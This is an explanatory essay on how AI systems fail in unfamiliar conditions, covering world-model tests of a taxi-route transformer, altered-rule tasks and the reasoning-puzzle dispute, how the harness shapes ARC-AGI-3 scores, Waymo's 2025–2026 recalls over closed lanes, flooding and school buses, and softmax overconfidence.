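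| Training routes | Forced move | 0% chance | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | random | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest | random | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | random | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |
| Shortest | lowest-ranked | 99 | 66 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest | lowest-ranked | 96 | 64 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | lowest-ranked | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 |

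MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* quotes Vafa as saying that closing 1% of the streets cut accuracy to 67%. This simplifies the test, which closed no streets but gave each step a 1% chance of a forced move. Rides in the shortest-path data averaged a little under 40 moves, so about $0.99^{38}\approx 68\%$ of them would have had no forced move. Since 66% to 69% of rides were valid, a single forced move apparently spoiled most of the rides in which it happened. The article also says that detours made all the navigation models fail, but the random-walk model was still right more than 90% of the time when the researchers overrode half its moves.

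### Testing for a map inside the model

Vafa and colleagues tested whether the models had learned the street map. The models did well on the usual tests. Their top-ranked move was legal almost every time, and a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal values, could recover the taxi's current intersection in more than 90% of cases.

The researchers argue that the legal-move test is too easy to pass. Their example is a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping disks until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, regardless of the board, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time because columns are almost never full. Evaluators have to look at longer sequences of moves to detect that the program ignores the board.

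Let $q(s)$ be the taxi's true situation after a sequence $s$, meaning its current intersection and its destination. Let $L^W(q)$ be the set of continuations that the real streets allow from there, and $L^m(s)$ the set to which the model gives a non-negligible probability. The model has recovered the map if

$$L^m(s)=L^W(q(s))$$

for every legal sequence $s$. The *compression* test takes two different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, and checks that the model allows the same continuations after both. The *distinction* test takes routes to different situations and checks that the model can find continuations that are legal from one and illegal from the other. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shortest-path, noisy and random-walk models scored 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50 for compression. For distinction, they found 0.20, 0.24 and 1.00 of the continuations that separate the two situations.

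The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes for 6,400 pairs of starting points and destinations, keeping every intersection in its real place. An algorithm followed each route and added a street only when no existing one would fit, with limits on the length of streets and the number leaving each intersection. The resulting map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. For comparison, the researchers corrupted random moves in correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The map from those routes was much closer to the real Manhattan, so the model's errors were not just random.

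Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-walk model. They could read the current intersection from the model's internal values with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. The model also used this information. When they changed the taxi's position in the model's internal values to a different intersection, the model chose the right move for that intersection in 93% of 200 test scenes, compared with none without the edit.

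They attribute the illegal moves to the model losing track of where it is. The model stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns. When the signal for the current position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, and the model makes a move that is legal there. That move is often legal at the current position too, because intersections with the same legal moves have similar patterns. The signal became especially weak when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its destination. Such states made up 0.1% of the model's usual conditions but 5.4% of those in the test that produced the strange map. If the errors cluster in this way, they would look quite different from evenly scattered errors, which may be why the check with corrupted routes suggested a bad map.

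Beckmann and colleagues then strengthened the correct position signal after each move. The share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success in their version of the detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. More than a quarter of the detour rides still failed, so the weak signal explains only part of the problem.

This improves the case only for the random-walk model, which already handled most detours well. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 12.7% of intersections in the shortest-path model and 17.1% in the noisy model. Those two models completed at most 8% of their rides when the chance of a forced move was 10%. The kind of route in the training data probably matters most, because a taxi that always takes the best route gives no examples of recovering from a wrong turn. The noisy model had as many parameters as the random-walk model and a third as many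 training rides, yet it did no better than the much smaller shortest-path model.

Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the board game Othello. A model trained on championship games failed immediately when the researchers forced it to make unusual moves, while one trained on artificial games played almost perfectly. Good players avoid bad positions, so their games contain few examples of how to play from them.

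### Familiar tasks with changed rules

Large language models have much more varied training data than a taxi model, so their data may include more examples of mistakes. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa compares the title's question to the difference between Kepler and Newton. Both could predict the planets' orbits, but Newton's ideas also worked on new problems. One way to look for this difference in a language model is to change a rule in a task it does well.

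Suppose someone asks a model for 57 + 26 in base nine, where each column counts up to eight before carrying. Seven plus six is thirteen, or one nine and four units, so we write 4 and carry 1. Five plus two plus one is eight, so the answer is 84. A model that has mostly memorised base-ten sums might answer 83, which is correct only in base ten.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, compared ordinary and altered versions of 11 tasks and found that GPT-4 did consistently and substantially worse on the altered ones. It still did better on them than pure memorisation would allow, so the title's choice between reasoning and reciting is too stark. A fall in accuracy can mean that the model has no general method, or that it has one but sometimes reverts to the usual procedure. People who can add also make more mistakes in base nine than in base ten.

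*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) looked for similar weaknesses in mathematics by changing the details of school word problems. Vafa and colleagues applied their own measures to language models of the same period, using puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two different sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it often gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were possible, resulting in a compression score of 0.21.

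GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its failures are weak evidence of which altered tasks a 2026 model would get wrong. The test design is still useful, because comparing scores on the original and altered versions of a task separates its difficulty from its familiarity better than a single score does. Testers have to keep changing the altered tasks, though, because developers may train on them once they are public, which would make a task like base-nine arithmetic familiar too.

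### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In 2025 the argument moved to *reasoning models*, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested them on puzzles that become harder with more disks, checkers, blocks or people to ferry across a river. It compared each reasoning model with a similar model that answers directly, for example DeepSeek's R1 with V3. On easy puzzles the direct models did as well or better, and wrote less text. On puzzles of medium difficulty the reasoning models did better. On the hardest puzzles the accuracy of both fell to zero, and the paper concluded that reasoning only delays the failure and doesn't remove the fundamental limit behind it.

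*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, replied that the tests had measured something other than reasoning, because some answers were too long for the models to write out in full and some puzzles had no solution. The second objection is plainly right where it applies, since failing an impossible puzzle is no evidence against a model, but it can't explain the collapse on puzzles that do have solutions.

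The *Comment* also points out that the length of a solution is a poor measure of how hard the problem is. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $N$ disks, this takes at least $2^N-1$ moves, so ten disks need 1,023 moves and fifteen need 32,767, but the rule for choosing the next move is the same throughout.

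Even without a limit on output, small errors would add up. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time (an invented figure) and one wrong move counts as failure. Its chance of a perfect solution for $N$ disks is $0.999^{2^N-1}$, which is 88% for seven disks, 36% for ten and under 2% for twelve. On a graph this would look like a sudden collapse, even though the model's accuracy on each move stays the same.

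The original result still has meaning, because someone who needs all 4,095 moves has a failed answer whatever the cause. But the remedy depends on the cause. If the model has learned the method but makes occasional slips, an organisation can have it write a short program that produces the moves, or check each move as it goes. The *Comment* recommended accepting answers in other forms for this reason. Neither remedy will help if the model hasn't learned the method.

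The reply also overstated its case by reducing the issue to "reasoning" against "typing". Keeping track of a long task is part of doing it, as the taxi model showed when it lost track of its position. The models in the dispute are now old, and in 2026 a different benchmark measured more directly how far test conditions can lower a score.

### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, publishes a series of tests that it designs to be easy for people and hard for AI (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). The first version, from 2019, consisted of static puzzles. Scores on it mostly stayed below 20% until 2024, according to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on that version and 90.4% on its harder successor, The Decoder reported.

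*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the third version of the benchmark, which replaces static puzzles with small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to learn what each action does and what counts as winning by trying things. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The games use no language and little outside knowledge, so a model can't rely on having read about them. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so a player who wins by trying everything will score badly.

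People can solve all of the games, though individual testers may not have solved every one. The foundation tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and its baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who finished it. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.50%.

That summer, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored very low on these games, although it had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI says that it was "puzzled". The cause was largely the *harness*, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's actions back to the game. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its earlier reasoning between moves and the software condensed long histories instead of losing them (*compaction*). With the new settings,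 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter, the model can use its developer's memory features, which for OpenAI are the two settings above. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September 2026 scores, in per cent, for OpenAI's next flagship model at each level of reasoning effort.

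| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Each row compares the same model on the same unpublished games. ARC Prize says that the Standard harness provides all the information needed to solve each game, so the gap mostly reflects how well the model retains what it learns during a game. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. A low score in the Standard harness is therefore weak evidence that the model can't work out unfamiliar rules.

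The best adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used about half as many tokens, presumably because the model did not have to work the same things out again.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model "saturates" the benchmark, and news reports compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7% on the same harness. TNW notes that its own launch coverage made the mismatched comparison. The like-for-like improvement is still very large, and much of what the adapter added was also available to Sol.

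Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a different criticism, that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation. That doesn't fit ARC Prize's description of the adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning and condenses its history but includes no instructions on how to play. A better objection is that the preserved reasoning is hidden from outsiders, so a tester can read the notes Astra writes in the Standard harness but not everything it carries forward in the adapter.

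*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) argues that changing a game's description, leaving out its pictures or adding a new kind of action produces a different test, even if the underlying task stays the same. It therefore makes little sense to ask which of the two scores is the true one. A company that runs Astra with OpenAI's memory features should expect a score closer to the one in the right-hand column. A company that sends it requests through its own software and discards the earlier reasoning may get a score closer to the one on the left.

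ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it won. In the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation now describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern in which a leading model that understands how a game works generally plays about as efficiently as a person. An average score of 62.7% can therefore combine games the model plays very well with games in which it makes almost no progress.

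How far this carries over to other work is uncertain. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* says that the games make the same demands on an agent as real-world tasks. The foundation's September analysis is more careful, stressing that the games have fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format. In the games, the same action in the same state always has the same result, which isn't true of driving on a flooded road or helping a distressed customer.

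### Fewer failures, harder to find

There is strong evidence that broad training makes models much less brittle, and some people conclude from results like these that it will remove brittleness altogether. The model trained on the routes of wandering taxis was much sturdier than the one trained on optimal routes, and large language models learn from far more varied data than either. AI systems took about five years to beat the first ARC-AGI test. On the third, the best score in the Standard harness rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in about six months. The games were unpublished, so a model could not have reached that score by only reciting its training data.

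Others think that broad training only shifts failures to less familiar tasks. They can point to the ARC-AGI series, in which models that did well on static puzzles failed almost completely at interactive games. But the designers choose tasks that current models find hard, so a low score at launch is expected. It shows that such tasks exist but doesn't measure how often an ordinary user meets one. In the flood calculation at the start, the benchmark would supply the error rate for one kind of rare situation but not its weight.

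The same selection weakens the optimistic case, because developers knew what kind of game to prepare for once the format was public. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a custom system that had already reached 100% on the public demonstration games by late July. Astra's unpublished games were new, but by September their type was known. Some of the progress may have come from the training distribution growing to include such games, as when a carmaker adds snow to its training images.

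The claim that the boundary only moves may also be impossible to disprove, since any success can count as another move. A better test is to fix one kind of unfamiliar task and track the error rate as models improve. That rate has fallen a great deal on the three ARC-AGI versions, so the claim seems too pessimistic.

The evidence better supports the claim that the boundary becomes harder to locate. Beckmann and colleagues could describe the taxi model's worst conditions in one sentence, as late in a ride and far from the destination. Nobody has a comparable description for Astra. Even OpenAI, with full access to Sol, did not predict that it would fail on games that ordinary people can solve. The failure depended on two software settings that were unlikely to appear on a list of unfamiliar situations. The Astra table is also puzzling, because in the Standard harness the model scored twice as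 high with no reasoning effort as with low effort.

Part of this difficulty comes from the improvement itself. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a tester needs about $3/r$ randomly chosen cases, where $r$ is the failure rate. That is about 30 cases if the system fails one time in ten, and 3,000 if it fails one time in a thousand. Testing a more reliable model therefore takes more cases or better-targeted ones, but users who have seen it succeed many times may feel less need to test it.

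Organisations should therefore test the model with the harness and settings they will actually use, and test again when any of these changes. D'Amour and colleagues' results are a reason to retest an image classifier after retraining. A language model needs retesting even when its parameters stay the same, because it can behave very differently if a supplier, or the organisation's own programmers, changes how much of the conversation it keeps.

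## Robotaxis at closed, flooded and police-controlled roads

People can usually check a language model's answer or ask again, but a driverless taxi that misreads a closed road may already be driving on it. Detailed public records of such mistakes exist for Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, because American vehicle makers must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the reports. Waymo wrote these reports, so they give the company's own account. Waymo can carry out this kind of recall without taking any car off the road, because it owns all its cars and can send them new software. Each report gives the share of vehicles with the defect as 100%, because the cars run the same program.

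The cars in these reports went where they shouldn't have gone for quite different reasons. Suppose the software estimates a probability $p$ that the lane ahead is closed. It also assigns a cost $C$ to driving in a closed lane and a cost $A$ to avoiding it, for example by braking hard in fast traffic. It should keep out if

$$pC>A.$$

With invented costs of $C=100$ for entering a closed road and $A=5$ for avoiding the road, the car should keep out whenever $p$, the probability that the road is closed, is above 5%. It will still enter if it fails to recognize an unfamiliar sign and the software puts $p$ at 2%. It will also enter if $p$ is 60% but the software sets $C$ at 6, because $0.6\times 6=3.6$ is less than 5. This is a failure of ranking, because the software detects the closure but gives something else more weight. A car can also get these numbers right but respond too weakly, by slowing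 where it should stop. Waymo's reports don't describe its software in these terms, and the real program weighs many more things. The distinction still matters because training on more pictures of road signs would help only with recognition.

### Closed freeway lanes

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists one event on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April in which its cars in Phoenix did not recognise signs closing a freeway ramp and drove past them into construction zones. The road crews had planned these closures in advance, so a car with an up-to-date list of them would not have needed to read the signs. Waymo's internal safety committee restricted freeway driving until the company had introduced measures including "improved awareness and response to freeway closures".

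On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a lane closure and entered freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo says the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. Ranking hazards wrongly and failing to recognise a closure are different problems, but Waymo does not say which of them affected each car or name the other hazards.

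CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* includes a passenger's account of a ride that May. Elliot Slade, who was riding with his fiancée, remembered construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and said the car sped up. Police chased it until it left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. In the report it sent to NHTSA on 17 June, Waymo promised better software and "additional operational protocols" but gave few details. The amended version of 2 July lists six changes.

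| Change | Where it helps |
|---|---|
| Better recognition of freeway construction zones | Before entry |
| More weight for construction zones relative to other freeway hazards | Before entry |
| Operational changes to identify planned construction zones and prevent entry | Before entry |
| Lower speed when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone | After entry |
| Better response to authorised emergency vehicles when the car detects that it may be in such a zone | After entry |
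| More capacity for remote assistance, in which a person at a distance advises the car | After entry |

The changes address both problems joined by the "and/or". Three of the six concern cars that may already be inside a construction zone, so Waymo evidently did not expect to prevent every entry. That is sensible, but two of those three share a weakness. A car that has missed the cones may also fail to detect that it is in a construction zone, and then it will neither slow down nor change how it responds to the police.

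Waymo began sending out the new software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June. By 29 June, every car capable of driverless operation had the update. In a press account, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter (2026) says only that the return came later in the year, which is compatible with a gradual return that began in late June.

### A flooded road in San Antonio

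On 20 April 2026, the day the committee began reviewing the Phoenix events, a Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026), this happened in San Antonio during extreme weather, and the car was empty. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross "and proceeded at reduced speed".

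The software recognized the water and slowed the car but didn't stop it, so the failure was in the response. Slowing down suits many uncertain hazards because it gives the software time to collect more information, and for a shallow puddle it is all a driver needs to do. It doesn't help much with deep water, because a slow car that keeps going still ends up in it. Waymo limits the defect to "higher speed roadways" without explaining why. One possible reason, though this is a guess, is that stopping on a fast road risks a rear-end collision, which would make the software less likely to stop there.

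The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the event, Waymo applied an interim remedy that narrowed the cars' operational design domain, the conditions in which they could drive. It used weather-related controls and new maps to exclude conditions with a raised risk of a flooded, higher-speed road. The remedy didn't change how the cars reacted to water, so in the flood calculation at the start, it lowers the weight of the rare situation but not the error rate within it.

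The restriction took effect within hours, and because it works whatever the cause of the failure, engineers didn't need to find the cause first. But it depends on someone predicting where the water will be. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, which suggests that the April limits were not enough. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it noted that Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy and required an amended report.

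### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights go off and the bus folds in its stop arm. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a school bus and then drove on too early. Waymo's explanation, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), is the clearest description of a ranking failure in any of these recalls.

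Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. The feature had not caused this problem before a software release of 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car waiting for a bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to clear the road when it should have kept waiting.

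In the first known event, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph and then continued before the school bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo linked 12 citations to the behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November. It released a correction between 5 and 17 November, outside its normal schedule, and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. The company reported no collisions and said the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the Austin school district listed 19 violations, including one in which a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

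### What the filings leave out about causes

Waymo left the field "Description of the cause" blank in all three reports, so attributing these failures to a gap in the training data is an inference.

That inference is most plausible for the missed signs in Phoenix. Waymo first offered freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to CBS News, so its driverless cars had probably met far fewer closed ramps than closed streets. But an outdated map could also have contributed, and part of the remedy concerns advance knowledge of planned closures. For the seven cars in the Bay Area, Waymo's wording is consistent with the software having recognised the construction zone but given it too little weight. If so, the fault might lie in priorities that engineers set by hand, priorities that the system learned, or both.

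The school-bus failures seem to have come from a software change rather than missing data. The buses and stop arms were the same in September as in July, but Waymo had released new software in August. D'Amour and colleagues found the same danger in retrained image classifiers, and ordinary test scores gave little warning of it. The filing doesn't show how Waymo tested the August release, so we can't tell whether the company missed the problem because its tests included few school buses or for some other reason.

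### The events of November 2026

Waymo's cars had been back on freeways for about three months when a new series of incidents began in closed lanes. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which summarises the company's later filing, counts eight between 1 October and 6 November 2026, and three more on 9 November.

The incident that drew the most attention from the state came on 5 November, when three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were carrying out a traffic break. Potter writes that video shows an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, one or more patrol cars switch on their lights and zigzag slowly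 across all the lanes to slow the traffic behind them, usually so that crews can clear debris or a crash. Hogan had never heard of the manoeuvre before moving to California but slowed down anyway, because a police car swerving with its lights on strongly suggests that drivers should.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The ban applies to both of the company's permits, for carrying passengers and for driverless testing (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). The department said the cars were an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working (The Straits Times, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). It added that the November events followed an earlier restriction and corrective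 measures taken after similar events in May (CBS News).

The ban became public on 17 November, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips everywhere. Waymo had offered freeway service in five of its 13 operating areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Trips on ordinary streets continued, as did freeway tests with a trained specialist behind the wheel.

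On 20 November Waymo announced two recalls, which it had filed the day before. Both cover 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo had not finished a repair for the recall over closed freeway lanes, number 26E086. The company attributes the events to "unusual circumstances" in which a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving there (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). AutoSpies reports that the cars will stay off freeways until Waymo has a remedy, much as the April limits kept them away from places likely to flood.

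The other recall, 26E087, concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. On 8 May 2026, an officer at an intersection signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped. Crossing traffic then briefly blocked the car's view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

The car recognised the signal, gave it priority and responded strongly enough, but stopped obeying it once the officer was out of view, which makes this failure different from those described so far. A signal to stop applies until someone withdraws it, so a driver has to remember it even after the person who gave it has disappeared behind a truck. The failure resembles that of GPT-5.6 Sol, which did badly on unfamiliar games until OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning between moves. The software may have discarded the signal,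 or kept it and treated it as expired, and the published accounts don't show which. Waymo began sending out a correction in mid-September and finished on 6 November. Officers direct traffic by hand when traffic lights fail, which can happen during a power cut like the one in San Francisco that left robotaxis shut down in the streets.

The freeway ban was still in force after the two recalls, when SlashGear published *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up*. Potter reports that the DMV had set no timetable for lifting it. The department wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards.

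### A good average and a bad situation

Potter reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. In December 2025, BGR gave the company's figures as 91% and 80%, so the claimed advantage grew during the year of the recalls. The *Los Angeles Times* analyzed federal data for its article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. This independently supports the trend, but not the size of the advantage over human drivers.

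The same article reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more of them on the road. Total crashes can rise even when the crash rate per mile falls. For example, if a fleet drives four times as many miles and its crash rate falls by a quarter, it has $4\times 0.75=3$ times as many crashes. A larger fleet also encounters more closed lanes, so a constant error rate at closures will produce more incidents each month.

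Even a very high risk in one situation can disappear into the average. Take an invented human rate of one injury crash per million miles. A driverless fleet with 82% fewer would have 0.18. Now suppose that one mile in 10,000 runs through a closed construction zone, and that the driverless car is a hundred times as dangerous there as the average human driver is overall. Its total rate becomes

$$0.9999\times 0.18+0.0001\times 100\approx 0.19$$

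per million miles, which is still 81% below the human rate. The headline figure has moved by a single point.

Waymo's actual closed-lane events had even less effect on its crash figures, because the company reports that none of them caused a collision. Driving past road workers at speed counts toward a crash rate only if the car hits something. CBS News quotes the company as saying it provides more than half a million trips a week, so the eleven incidents between 1 October and 9 November came to about one for every 260,000 trips. Most of those trips never went near a closed freeway lane, so the rate that matters is failures per closure encountered. Calculating it requires the number of closures the cars handled correctly, which Waymo's recall reports don't include.

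The crash comparison is reasonably good evidence for a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a taxi, but a department deciding whether driverless cars belong on freeways needs different figures. The comparison covers all of the company's driverless miles with riders, and freeway miles are probably a small share of them, since the freeway service was less than a year old when the October incidents began and Waymo had suspended it for more than a month of that time. The people most exposed to the remaining risk are road crews, who have not chosen to use the service. Some defenders of the company may feel that regulators are punishing a safe driver for harmless mistakes, and people do drive into closed lanes too. It would be useful to know how often they do so on freeways. Waymo's safety board looked at a similar figure for school buses, the rate at which human drivers pass them illegally.

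Human drivers are also less likely to repeat one another's mistakes. If one driver misreads a set of cones, we can predict little about the next. Waymo's cars share the same software, so when one misreads the cones, the next is likely to do the same, which is presumably how seven cars made the same mistake on one day.

### Repairing one situation at a time

Hogan expects robotaxis to learn these situations one at a time, as human drivers do, with each recall adding another. This view has some merit because the June software reached every driverless car in 13 days, faster than any driving school could teach several thousand people to recognise a new kind of road closure. If each repair keeps working, the number of unsolved situations should fall.

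The closed-lane events fit this view poorly because they were repeats. Waymo introduced measures to keep its cars out of freeway closures after the April events in Phoenix, but seven cars entered a closure in May. It changed the software in June, but the incidents resumed in October. "Construction zone" is a single entry on a list of situations, but it covers closures with different cones, signs, lighting, lane layouts and surrounding traffic. A repair designed around the known events may work for closures that resemble them and fail for others. That would match what Geirhos and colleagues found with shortcuts, though without the November filing's full technical explanation, this is only one possible explanation. A later software release could also have undone part of the June repair, as the August 2025 release disrupted the cars' behaviour around school buses.

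Waymo had made two related improvements to its cars, but neither, as described, covered the traffic break on Interstate 280, in which a patrol car wove across an open freeway. In June, it improved their response to emergency vehicles, but said this applied when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. In the autumn, it improved their response to officers directing traffic at intersections. A human driver who understood why police give such instructions would not have needed to be taught about traffic breaks separately.

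The school bus incidents are weaker evidence that Waymo's 2025 correction failed than the headlines suggest. In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the correction had worked. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, in The Straits Times, reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had installed it. But the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the correction, and the period since then is about a year. If, to use invented numbers, 8 incidents happened in those two months and 12 in the following year, most would have come after the correction even though the monthly rate had fallen from four to one. Waymo says that it has received no citations since March 2026, which is also consistent with an improvement, although police don't issue a citation for every violation.

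Still, a correction that only reduces how often robotaxis pass stopped school buses does not remove the defect. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes NHTSA as aiming to find the causes of the later events. If the cause is the same as before, the correction was incomplete; if it is different, Waymo fixed one way of passing a school bus and another remained.

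Ranking failures are especially hard to repair one by one, because each involves a pair of considerations. Waymo's school-bus correction settled a conflict between staying put and clearing the way, and the June remedy settled one between construction zones and other freeway hazards. A program that weighs 20 considerations has $20\times 19/2=190$ pairs that could conflict, and some conflicts appear only when a third factor is present. Engineers can't wait for a recall to reveal each conflict. They need either a more general ordering, such as one that always puts people on foot ahead of traffic flow, or a car that can detect when its rules don't settle a situation.

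Until they have one of these, restricting where the cars drive is the more dependable measure. Waymo loses its freeway service, and the restriction works only for conditions that someone can identify in advance, but the company doesn't need to understand the fault. When the company asks to return, it will have difficulty proving that the cars are ready. To show with 95% confidence that they fail at fewer than one closure in a thousand, Waymo would need about 3,000 closures without a failure, by the rule given earlier for rare errors. The closures would have to differ in place and arrangement, because seven cars passing the same cones on the same day amount to roughly one test of the software.

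## Detecting unfamiliar conditions and declining to act

A system can decline a task it is likely to get wrong only if its software has some sign that the conditions are unfamiliar or the answer is unreliable. Detection alone isn't enough. In San Antonio, Waymo's software detected the water, but the car kept going. Still, every planned response to unfamiliar conditions starts with detection, and the easiest sign to obtain is the confidence that most systems already compute for each answer.

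### Confidence and calibration

*Calibration* is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days she gives a 70% chance of rain. Like an error rate, calibration depends on the conditions as well as the system. A system that relies on the shortcut in the earlier worked example and reports 95% confidence is perfectly calibrated in training. When conditions change, its calculation stays the same, so it still reports 95% confidence but is right only 20% of the time.

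Classifiers usually compute their confidence with the *softmax* formula. The network gives each of $K$ classes a score $f_k(x)$, and the formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k(x)=\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K}e^{f_r(x)}}.$$

These probabilities always add up to one, so a cat-and-dog classifier that receives a picture of a toaster has to divide all of its probability between cat and dog. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of 5 and 0 give 99.3% for the first class, and so do scores of 105 and 100.

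One might hope that a toaster would get roughly equal scores for both classes, but Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a very common kind of network behaves differently. A ReLU is a unit that passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from such units divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a linear function, $f_k(x)=v_k\cdot x+a_k$. If we multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the gap between the scores of two classes is

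$$\alpha\,(v_k-v_r)\cdot x+(a_k-a_r),$$

which grows in proportion to $\alpha$. The class with the steepest slope pulls away from the others, and its softmax probability approaches 1. For example, if we ignore the constants, a gap of 0.5 gives a confidence of 62%. At ten times the distance the gap is 5 and the confidence 99.3%, and at twenty times it is above 99.99%. The theorem covers almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have identical slopes in a region, and Hein and colleagues could hardly imagine a normally trained network that breaks this condition.

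*Temperature scaling*, a standard fix for overconfidence, divides all the scores by a constant $T$ before applying the softmax. It can restore calibration on familiar inputs, but far from the training data it only makes the $\alpha$ needed for a given confidence $T$ times larger.

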